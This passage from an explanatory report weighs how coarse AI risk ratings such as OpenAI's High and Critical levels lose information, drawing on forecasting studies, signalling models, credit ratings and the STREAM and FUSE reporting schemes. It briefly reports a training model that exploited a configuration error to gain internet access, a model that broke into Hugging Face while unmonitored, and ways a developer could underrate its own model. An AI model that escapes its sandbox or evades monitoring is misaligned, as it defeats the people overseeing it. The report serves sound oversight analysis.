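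OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers many kinds of evidence when it decides on a level, so the level may contain information that no single score does. A reader could reasonably prefer the level to one benchmark result. The theorem implies only that a rational reader would do at least as well with all the evidence the group saw as with the level alone. It also assumes that reading the evidence takes no time or effort, and that developers would run and report the same tests regardless of what they were required to publish.

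### Different users need different bands

The cut point for buying protection is C / (r × L), where C is the cost of the protection, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss from an incident. Users who face the same model and the same prices will still have different cut points if they would lose different amounts in an incident.

Three hypothetical companies can each buy safeguards that cost 20 and remove 90% of the risk. They are deciding how to treat four models with yearly incident probabilities of 0.2%, 1%, 4% and 8%.

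| Company | Loss from an incident | Cut point | Models worth protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 400 | 5.6% | 8% |
| Hospital group | 1,000 | 2.2% | 4%, 8% |
| Power company | 5,000 | 0.4% | 1%, 4%, 8% |

A scale with two levels and a boundary at 2% gives the hospital group all the information it needs. But the power company can't tell the 0.2% model from the 1% model. If the two are equally common, it protects itself against both, spending 20 on the 0.2% model to prevent an expected loss of 9. The shop has the same problem with the 4% and 8% models.

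Four levels, with boundaries at 0.5%, 2% and 5%, would serve all three companies. But a fourth company with a different threshold might need another boundary, and so might the hospital group if it could choose between two strengths of safeguard. As the number of users and possible actions grows, the levels have to become so narrow that the developer might as well publish the probability.

A developer choosing a short scale has to decide whose decisions the scale will serve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments", so the boundaries lie where OpenAI changes what it does. This design is sensible for OpenAI, but a hospital or a power company has no reason to expect its own decisions to change at the same points.

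### What rounding did to real forecasts

Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, but a coarse forecast can lose accuracy even when everyone agrees on the range it covers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work in teams and some to receive an hour of training. Each year it named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

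The volunteers gave their forecasts as percentages. Friedman and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With two categories, for example, every forecast above 50% became 75%. They compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

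The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on average, with the median across questions in brackets.

| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| 3 | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 7, equal widths | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |

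Better forecasters lost more accuracy. The percentages for superforecasters are very large partly because their original scores were so low. A 95% forecast that becomes 75% scores 0.0625 even if the event happens. The superforecasters' score on the median question was 0.032, which nobody could have matched with two categories. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories.

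The position of the categories mattered as well as their number. US intelligence guidelines also use seven categories, but the ones at the two ends are narrow ("remote" covers 1% to 5%). With these categories, the superforecasters' average loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%. Most of the loss with equal categories therefore came from grouping very unlikely events with fairly unlikely ones, and people worried about tail risk need to tell those apart.

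Less skilled forecasters had more trouble with extreme probabilities. Among forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding to seven equal categories improved the median Brier score across all forecasters by 0.5%. With a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many of these forecasters were probably overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

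This is consistent with Blackwell, whose rational user would know that a forecaster who says 1% is often wrong and would adjust the number before acting on it. A user who takes the number at face value may do better with a rounded one. For AI developers, this means a precise estimate of a small risk is useful if the people producing it are good at such estimates, or if readers know how far to trust it.

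It is hard to find out whether AI testers are good at such estimates. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so they soon learned whether they had been right. But someone who gives a model a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe may wait decades to learn whether one occurs. If testers are no better than the untrained volunteers, they would gain little by replacing seven categories with exact probabilities.

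The comparison may be too pessimistic in another respect, because many capability tests measure what a model can do today. Friedman and colleagues expected people to judge the present more precisely than the future, though they had no data to check this. Testers can also run a model many times and calculate a margin of error, which they can't do for a single judgement about North Korea.

Applying the percentages in the table directly to AI ratings is also risky. OpenAI's scale has three categories if "below High" is counted as one, but they are not equal ranges of probability, and each combines several quantities. The researchers measured the accuracy of rounded and unrounded forecasts, but did not test how real decision-makers would act on them. Their measure, the Brier score, gives little weight to differences between small probabilities. In the first invented example, treating the 0.2%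 and 8% models as 4.1% each worsens the expected Brier score by only about 4%, but raises the company's average loss by 61%, from 15 to 24.1.

### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

In April 2025 OpenAI made the scale in its Preparedness Framework coarser by removing the two lower levels, Low and Medium. OpenAI explains in the change log for version 2 that these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the changes were meant to shift the company's efforts towards safeguards against the most severe risks (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*).

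OpenAI's explanation is sound for decisions about release. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model that scored either Low or Medium with its safeguards in place. A coarser scale is harmless when the best action is the same at every level it merges, as it was here.

The top of the Medium level was still useful as the target that safeguards had to meet before release. Version 2 instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI now considers it flawed to test safeguards by repeating the capability evaluations on the protected model, and instead assesses each safeguard separately. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regards the new requirement as mostly the same as the old one, though he doubts that OpenAI's safeguards can meet it.

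OpenAI had also planned to use the lower levels to prepare for higher ones. In the 2023 version, it predicted that watching "gradations of risk" would help it get ahead of growing threats and choose more tailored safeguards. Its preparedness team was to update a scorecard with a level for each area of risk and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. OpenAI later wrote that the lower levels played no part in the work. If so, they presumably did not help much with this planning either.

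People outside the company had different decisions to make. In 2023, a model was rated Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its information was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and Medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with making a known threat. In cybersecurity, a model could be rated Medium if it at least halved the time attackers needed for important tasks.

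Version 2 has no level for a model that helps experts make known biological weapons but doesn't help novices enough to count as High. A government office that regulates orders of synthetic DNA might want to tighten its rules as soon as models begin to help trained biologists. The office could have acted when a model moved from Low to Medium on the old scale, but on the new scale it would see no change until a model reached High.

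Mowshowitz objects to the removal of the lower levels for a similar reason. He found that the four levels helped him compare models and think about how dangerous they were, and they gave readers a clear chart. For GPT-4 Turbo, he had estimated 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.8 for autonomy on a scale where Low was 1 and Critical was 4. He accepts that the lower levels could look useless, because every OpenAI model would be at least Low, any decent model was by then at least Medium, and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models.

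His decimals suggest that even four levels were too few for his purposes. They also imply equal steps between levels, which OpenAI never claimed. His strongest point is that people need to track a risk well before it becomes severe, which they can't do with a scale that starts at High.

Persuasion is the clearest example of this problem. OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios, when the company stopped evaluating it under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Readers who had been watching for a move from Medium to High no longer had a rating to follow.

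Restoring the Medium level would now do little good in biology and cybersecurity. If every new model is at least Medium, the level no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has also promised to publish its capability evaluations in each area for major releases, although it may summarize or redact them. Readers who study these results can still follow a model's progress below High. Since 2026, readers concerned about cyberattacks have had a greater need for distinctions within High.

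### Six months at High

OpenAI's leading models stayed at High in cybersecurity from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 until 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Anyone who followed only the level would have seen no change for six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4). The institute says newer models have exceeded this trend, so the growth may have been larger.

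This is an estimate for leading models in general, not a measurement of OpenAI's models. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more harm. OpenAI first treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so part of the growth may have happened before a model clearly met the definition. Still, a level that stays the same while task length more than doubles is little help to someone deciding when to start preparing.

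The best time to start depends on how long the preparation takes. As an invented example, suppose that three organizations all need better defences by the time models can carry out attacks that would take a person 20 hours. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, they should start at these points:

| Organization | Time needed to prepare | Task length at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm installing updates | 1 month | 17 hours |
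| Hospital replacing its remote-access system | 6 months | 8 hours |
| Bank rebuilding its payment system | 12 months | 3.4 hours |

If a scale has a boundary at 20 hours, all three organizations learn of the danger only when it arrives, so the small firm is exposed for a month and the bank for a year. A boundary at 8 hours would give the hospital and the small firm enough time, but the bank would still start more than five months late. If task length doubled every three months instead, the hospital would have to start at 5 hours. The organizations therefore need to know how capable models are and how fast they are improving, but a level does not include either figure.

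OpenAI can start preparing before a level changes. In its 2023 framework, it noted that many safeguards take time to build, and described a scenario in which it forecasts a Critical cyber rating six months ahead and starts preparing immediately. Under version 2, OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Outsiders can prepare early only if OpenAI shares such forecasts or they work out the trend from published test results.

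OpenAI gave early notice in June 2025, when its models were approaching a High rating in biology, by publishing the steps it was taking to prepare. In August 2026, it announced its conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, but a hospital that needed six months to replace its remote-access system would have had to start in February to finish by then.

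## The case for coarse ratings, and its limits

The main argument for a scale with few levels is that its ratings may help people hold a developer to its promises, even when they contain too little information for a hospital to plan its defences. Other arguments concern noise in the tests, lay readers and security. Economists also have an argument about what a developer can credibly say about its own product.

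### Four practical arguments

Levels connect a finding to an action that the developer agreed to in advance. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. A developer facing an expensive delay has a motive to argue that its results are not so bad, and a commitment made earlier makes that harder. People who disagree about how soon serious risks will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

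This is a good argument for thresholds, but it does not justify leaving out the results. Police fine drivers for exceeding a speed limit and still write the exact speed on the ticket. Vague wording also weakens a company's promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The scores measure written policies, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

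Companies can also respond differently to similar findings. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at carrying out a cyberattack as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, but OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses.

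Another defence of coarse levels is that the tests are too noisy to support finer ones. If a model succeeds in half its attempts at an attack, a test of ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reporting the result to the nearest percentage point would overstate the test's precision.

Noise does limit how many levels are worth having. In this example, bands ten points wide would raise the error only from 15.8 points to about 16.1, so finer bands would be pointless. Bands 50 points wide would raise it to about 21, and they would not remove the noise. If a model needs at least five successes in ten runs to get the higher of two levels, one with a true success rate of 45% has about an even chance of getting it. Reporting a margin of error would deal with the false precision directly.

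A stronger argument for coarse ratings is that lay readers can understand them. Few people can interpret a score on a virology benchmark, but it is easy to remember that Critical is above High. People under time pressure may also need a simple rating they can act on, which is why forecasters give hurricanes categories from 1 to 5.

Hurricane categories also show how a memorable label can mislead. They depend only on wind speed, but *Fatalities in the United States from Atlantic Tropical Cyclones* (Rappaport, 2014) attributed roughly 90% of direct deaths over half a century to water, mostly from storm surges and flooding caused by rain. Someone who understands the scale correctly may therefore stay at home because a storm is "only" Category 1, and drown. Forecasters issue separate warnings about surges and floods for this reason. A developer could likewise put the level at the top of a report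 and the numbers underneath, which would keep the report just as easy for lay readers to use.

Security is the best reason to withhold some details. A list of the steps at which a model helped with a pathogen, or of the prompts that got past its refusals, could help an attacker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards under an earlier version of its policy, and shared it only with selected bodies, including the UK's AI institute. The Future of Life Institute also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds.

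But the number of test runs, the margin of error and the hours experts spent on a model would be of little use to someone making a weapon, and they are among the things a reader most needs to judge a rating. A rating can itself help an attacker, since "Critical" identifies a model worth stealing.

### What a biased sender can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) offers a deeper reason for coarse ratings. In their model, a sender has information that a receiver needs, but the two disagree somewhat about what the receiver should do. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that under these conditions the sender can credibly convey only which of a limited number of intervals contains the truth.

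Suppose that a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that the public takes precautions to match its estimate of the danger. Suppose also that the developer wants precautions 0.05 lower than the public would choose if it knew the truth. If the public believed exact reports, the developer of a model at 0.60 would report 0.55. The public would learn to add 0.05 to every report, the developer would then report a still lower number, and soon the public could learn nothing from exact reports.

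Three levels can survive this pressure if their boundaries are in the right places:

| Level | True danger | Public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

The developer of the model at 0.60 would like the public to estimate 0.55. If it truthfully reports Medium, the public estimates 0.70, which is 0.15 higher than the developer wants. If it falsely reports Low, the public estimates 0.27, which is 0.28 lower than it wants. The developer therefore tells the truth, because 0.70 is closer to the estimate it wants. It still wants the public to take some precautions, perhaps because an incident would hurt its business too.

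For the developer to report honestly at each boundary, each band must be narrower than the one below it by 0.2, which is four times the gap between what the developer and the public want. This limits the number of bands. A gap of 0.1 allows only two, and with a gap of 0.25 or more the public learns nothing from anything the developer says.

The credible scale is therefore finest at the dangerous end, where the developer's wish to understate the danger is least likely to explain the report. A scale with an open-ended top level is instead coarsest there. In this example, both sides do better on average with three levels than with two, and would do better still if the developer could prove exact results, so the model doesn't show that coarseness is good in itself.

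A developer that rates itself only partly meets Crawford and Sobel's assumptions. It usually knows much more than the public, and most readers cannot repeat its tests, but it may not know how dangerous its own model is. Readers also cannot be sure which way it is biased, because a low rating lets it avoid expensive safeguards, while a high one can attract customers who want powerful tools for defence. False claims are also risky, since government institutes test some models and a developer that misleads the public may lose the public's trust or face legal penalties.

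The prediction changes if a developer can prove its results. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a seller who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Buyers assume the worst about anything the seller withholds, so every seller whose evidence is better than the worst possible wants to show it, and in the simplest version of the model sellers disclose almost everything. Giving outside testers access moves AI developers closer to Milgrom's model, which weakens the case for coarse ratings.

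### Coarse grades that attract more applicants

In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) studied a certifier that can measure quality exactly and wants the public to be as well informed as possible. Sellers know their own quality but must pay to be certified. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that the certifier can sometimes inform the public better by publishing coarse grades instead of exact ones, because more sellers then apply.

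In an invented example, product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay according to the quality they expect, and certification costs the equivalent of 19 points of quality. If certificates report exact scores, products below 38 stay unrated, and buyers value each unrated product at the group's average, 19. The maker of a product worth 30 would keep only 11 after paying for certification, less than the 19 it gets by staying unrated.

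Now suppose the certifier reports only the bands 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100. A product worth 21 gets the lowest grade, so buyers value it at 30 and its maker keeps 11 after the fee. Unrated products are now worth 10 on average, so its maker does better by applying. The share of products with a rating rises from 62% to 80%. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls from about 46 to 33, even though buyers no longer see exact scores.

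OpenAI's ratings do not fit this model. There is no separate certifier, and OpenAI has promised to evaluate its major releases, so a coarser scale would not bring in models that would otherwise go untested. AILuminate is a closer match, because MLCommons does the grading and companies choose whether to seek a grade. A voluntary government review could also attract more developers if it published only "pass" or "fail".

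Even there, the gain comes from products in the middle of the range. The worst products in the example stay unrated, and in AI these might be the models most likely to contribute to a catastrophe. A regulator that can make testing compulsory doesn't need coarse grades to attract applicants.

### When a level has consequences

A level that triggers an expensive duty gives people a reason to stay just below it. American taxes on cars with poor fuel economy rise in steps, so a tiny improvement can save a carmaker a large sum. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car Notches* that carmakers adjusted their fuel economy ratings to land just on the favourable side of the steps. Such a car may really use slightly less fuel, but the tax saving is far out of proportion to the improvement.

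Credit ratings provide a more troubling example, because the raters themselves yielded to pressure for high ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and paid agencies to rate them. An AAA rating, the highest, let banks sell these securities to investors who could not or would not buy anything riskier. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* and found that a leading agency often gave the AAA rating to a larger share of a security than its own main model supported. These adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share. Securities with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades.

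The standard for AAA had also slipped. According to Griffin and Tang, 91.2% of the CDOs rated AAA before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next rating down. Investors could not detect either change from the rating.

AI developers have even more control than those banks did, because they test and rate their own models. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could spend less effort on elicitation, choose easier tests or interpret a word like "many" strictly. It could also train the model to be worse at the dangerous task, which would be a real safety improvement if the ability could not easily be restored. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from the level alone which of these the developer had done. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) called for mechanisms to hold developers accountable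 when they rate a model too low.

Hiring outside auditors would not fully solve the problem, as the credit agencies showed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies whose models they test. A panel convened by the state's governor has suggested that officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

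Changing a definition is harder to hide than slanting a test result, but companies can give good reasons for it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies explain their changes. The law may make vague commitments more attractive, because a developer can reduce its risk of fines by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

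OpenAI explained the changes in version 2 of its framework in 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported mixed reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but criticized OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. Her concern was partly about persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the framework. An independent safety researcher thought removing it was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

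None of this shows that an AI developer has deliberately underrated a model. The evidence from cars and credit shows what happens when large sums depend on a rating boundary, as they did for OpenAI in August 2026.

### OpenAI at the Critical threshold

OpenAI had already changed its promises about Critical models once before it had such a model. The 2023 rule barred further development of any model that still scored Critical with safeguards in place. Version 2 allowed OpenAI to resume work once it had specified adequate safeguards, but also required safeguards to be in place during development.

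On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. This was a preliminary assessment, not a formal rating, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). New security requirements, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights, stopped some work on Astra, while other work continued.

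Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal rating on 1 September, there may have been nothing left to halt, because OpenAI announced the same day that its safeguards were sufficient. But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. By the same rule, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August, and OpenAI should have stopped all further development unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. An outsider would need to know when OpenAI specified them to tell whether it was allowed to continue with smaller training runs.

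The commitment seems to have affected what OpenAI did. The company accepted extra computing costs, stopped some work and delayed its largest training run. It also gave Astra its highest rating, although the definition was loose enough that it could have argued for High, as a developer determined to game its own threshold probably would have. But the rating did not stop OpenAI from selling the model.

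OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI presented its new measures as part of a general tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. It had some reason to revise the text, since nobody in 2023 could have known exactly what a Critical model would look like.

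The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* was more sceptical. It pointed out that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework. It also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. It argued that until a new framework appeared, the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was the 20% of extra computing spent on monitoring.

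OpenAI said outside organizations would help with the revision, but it does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. It still used the Critical level when it released GPT-6 Cyber that month. On 18 November, the company described reviews at each stage of a model's development and said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Until the new text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the duty to halt has been tightened, loosened or removed.

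OpenAI's broadest known pause was a response to a failed safeguard rather than a change in capability level. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A capability scale can prompt a company to prepare, but this pause did not require triggering any rule about the High or Critical levels.

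Competition also makes it harder for a company to keep a promise to stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an OpenAI post, describes a plan for developers to agree on successive thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Such an agreement would reduce the advantage a rival could gain by continuing when another company stops. The plan doesn't set the exact thresholds, which developers would have the most reason to argue over.

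### Scales set by governments

If governments defined the levels, a developer could not rewrite them when they became inconvenient. So far, governments have mostly left the definitions to companies or kept their own unpublished.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define tiers for the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though companies can also use other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. This partly addresses the problem of an open-ended top level, because a company must add a higher tier when a model reaches the top one. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber, Tier 3, is worded almost exactly like Critical. If Astra belongs there, OpenAI would need a fourth tier to satisfy the Code. But each company writes its own definitions,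 so one company's Tier 2 may not match another's.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing US agencies to develop a voluntary review framework. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* reports that officials briefed the major AI companies on the completed framework on 4 August but did not plan to publish the details. Senate Democrats called for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the existing framework.

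Keeping the tests themselves secret might be justified, especially if they draw on classified knowledge of cyberattacks, but it is harder to justify keeping secret what the result means. If a developer announced that its model had "completed the government review", a hospital could not tell whether the reviewers had found no serious danger, recommended safeguards or only recorded what the model could do.

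Two proposals would give government reviews legal force. A House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, extendable by another 30, and generally to follow its recommendations before release. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to create a foreseeable near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

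Anthropic's proposal has a single cut point defined by harm, which *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) would call a risk threshold rather than a capability threshold. Two categories make sense because a judge needs a yes-or-no question. The size of the harm is clear, but the summary gives no figure for how likely it has to be. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths has a higher expected toll than a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths (100 deaths against 6), but a court might find only the 60 deaths foreseeable.

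An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes furthest towards a common scale. It is hosted on the Washington Sun's website, but it is unclear who wrote it. It calls for the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several other agencies to set hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have required safeguards. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that those safeguards matched the risk.

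The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Both show that a coarse scale can work when its main purpose is to specify precautions. Biosafety level 4, the highest, requires laboratory workers to use a sealed cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply. The level can serve this purpose without indicating how many people an escaped virus might kill.

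Nuclear hazard categories also depend on something inspectors can weigh. Under the Department of Energy's 1992 standard, a building with at least 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 could fall into Category 3, the least hazardous of the three, and one with at least 900 grams into Category 2. A given amount of plutonium is no more dangerous a year later, but an AI model can become more capable after its rating if someone gives it better tools or finds a better way to use it. Agencies could set AI hazard levels in six months, but they would still have to decide what to measure and how often to repeat the measurement.

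## Reports that keep the missing information

A company or agency that sets the levels can publish more than the level itself. Researchers and companies have proposed longer reports, profiles with several scores, wider scales and plain numbers. Each restores some of the missing information described so far but has its own drawbacks. Most of the evidence is about the measurements themselves, not whether they help readers make better decisions.

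### STREAM and the details behind a score

The simplest remedy is to keep the level and publish the evidence beside it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

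Under the checklist, a developer explains which threat a test relates to, which results would rule the capability in or out, and how it built and graded the test, and gives an example question. It describes the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. It reports statistics such as the mean and maximum score, the number of runs and the margin of error, and compares the model with human experts where possible. It also states what would prove its conclusions wrong, what it expects of models in the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

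Such a report would include most of what "Tern: High" left out in the first invented example. A forecast of near-term performance would also help organisations that need months to prepare.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or specific conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion.

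No single report came close to the best practice across all three. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

Leaving out results from a harder version of a test can hide progress between models. SecureBio recommends a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and its predecessor o1 scored 35%. OpenAI instead reported scores from an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both models scored 59% on it, which suggests no improvement, but the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

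Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. The reports came out before STREAM, so the scores describe a starting point, not how well developers comply. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and scoring a report takes some judgement. To limit bias, two of them scored most tests separately, all three discussed the differences, and the companies had a chance to object.

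Following STREAM takes staff time in the hurried weeks before a release, though McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. Where details might help an attacker, they suggest that the developer show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish its statement. A more basic limit is that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of testing, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a weak test perfectly.

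### FUSE's profile of a model

A buyer comparing a dozen models is unlikely to read a dozen long reports. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, offer something between a report and a grade. They tested 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology and gave each a profile, φ = ⟨K, D, (RR, H)⟩:

- **K**, knowledge, comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions, with a correction for difficulty and lucky guesses.
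- **D**, defence, is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model holds out when an automated attacker presses it through five rounds of conversation. There are 298 such scenarios.
- **RR** is the share of 200 risky questions to which the model gives no usable answer, because it refuses or returns nothing.
- **H** is the average severity, from 0 to 100, of the answers it does give.

Reporting knowledge and defence scores separately keeps information that pooling them would lose. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same knowledge score, so a single grade based on knowledge would give them the same rating, but their defence scores are 89.9 and 60.2.

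Jin and colleagues also calculate expected harm per question, EH = (1 − RR) × H, but leave it out of the profile. Two models that behave differently can have almost the same expected harm. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question with an average severity of 69.60, so its expected harm is also 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no usable answer to 10.5% of the questions, but its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.07, so its expected harm is 0.895 × 77.07 = 68.98.

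The difference between two such models can be much larger than this. In an invented example, Model A answers 40% of risky questions with a severity of 20, and Model B answers 10% with a severity of 80. Multiplying rate by severity gives 8 for both models. These products measure harm fairly only if an answer with a severity of 80 does four times as much damage as one with a severity of 20. If each 20-point increase means ten times the damage, the more severe answer does 1,000 times as much, and Model B's expected harm is 250 times Model A's.

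The product also assumes that people accept a refusal. If Model B's refusals are independent, an attacker who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. The product is more reasonable for ordinary users who ask only once.

RR combines refusals by the model with blocking by a filter outside it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no usable answer to 18% of the questions. It visibly refused 1% and returned empty replies to the other 17%, which Jin and colleagues attribute to an outside filter. With the empty replies counted as protection, Opus 4.8 has a lower expected harm than GPT-3.5-Turbo (63.93 against 69.60). Its figure would be 77.18 if the filter were switched off and the missing answers were as severe as the others. The filter also accounts for much of Opus 4's lead in defence. Opus 4's score drops from 89.9 to 72.8 in scenarios where at least one reply got through.

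The numbers are better for ranking models than for measuring danger. An AI model did the grading, and three human experts checked 50 of its severity scores. The experts agreed closely with one another, but the AI judge's scores averaged 60.4, compared with 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 for the experts. The judge's defence scores were too high, especially in conversations the experts considered unsafe. The knowledge questions are also mostly about ordinary science, with only 304 about specific hazards.

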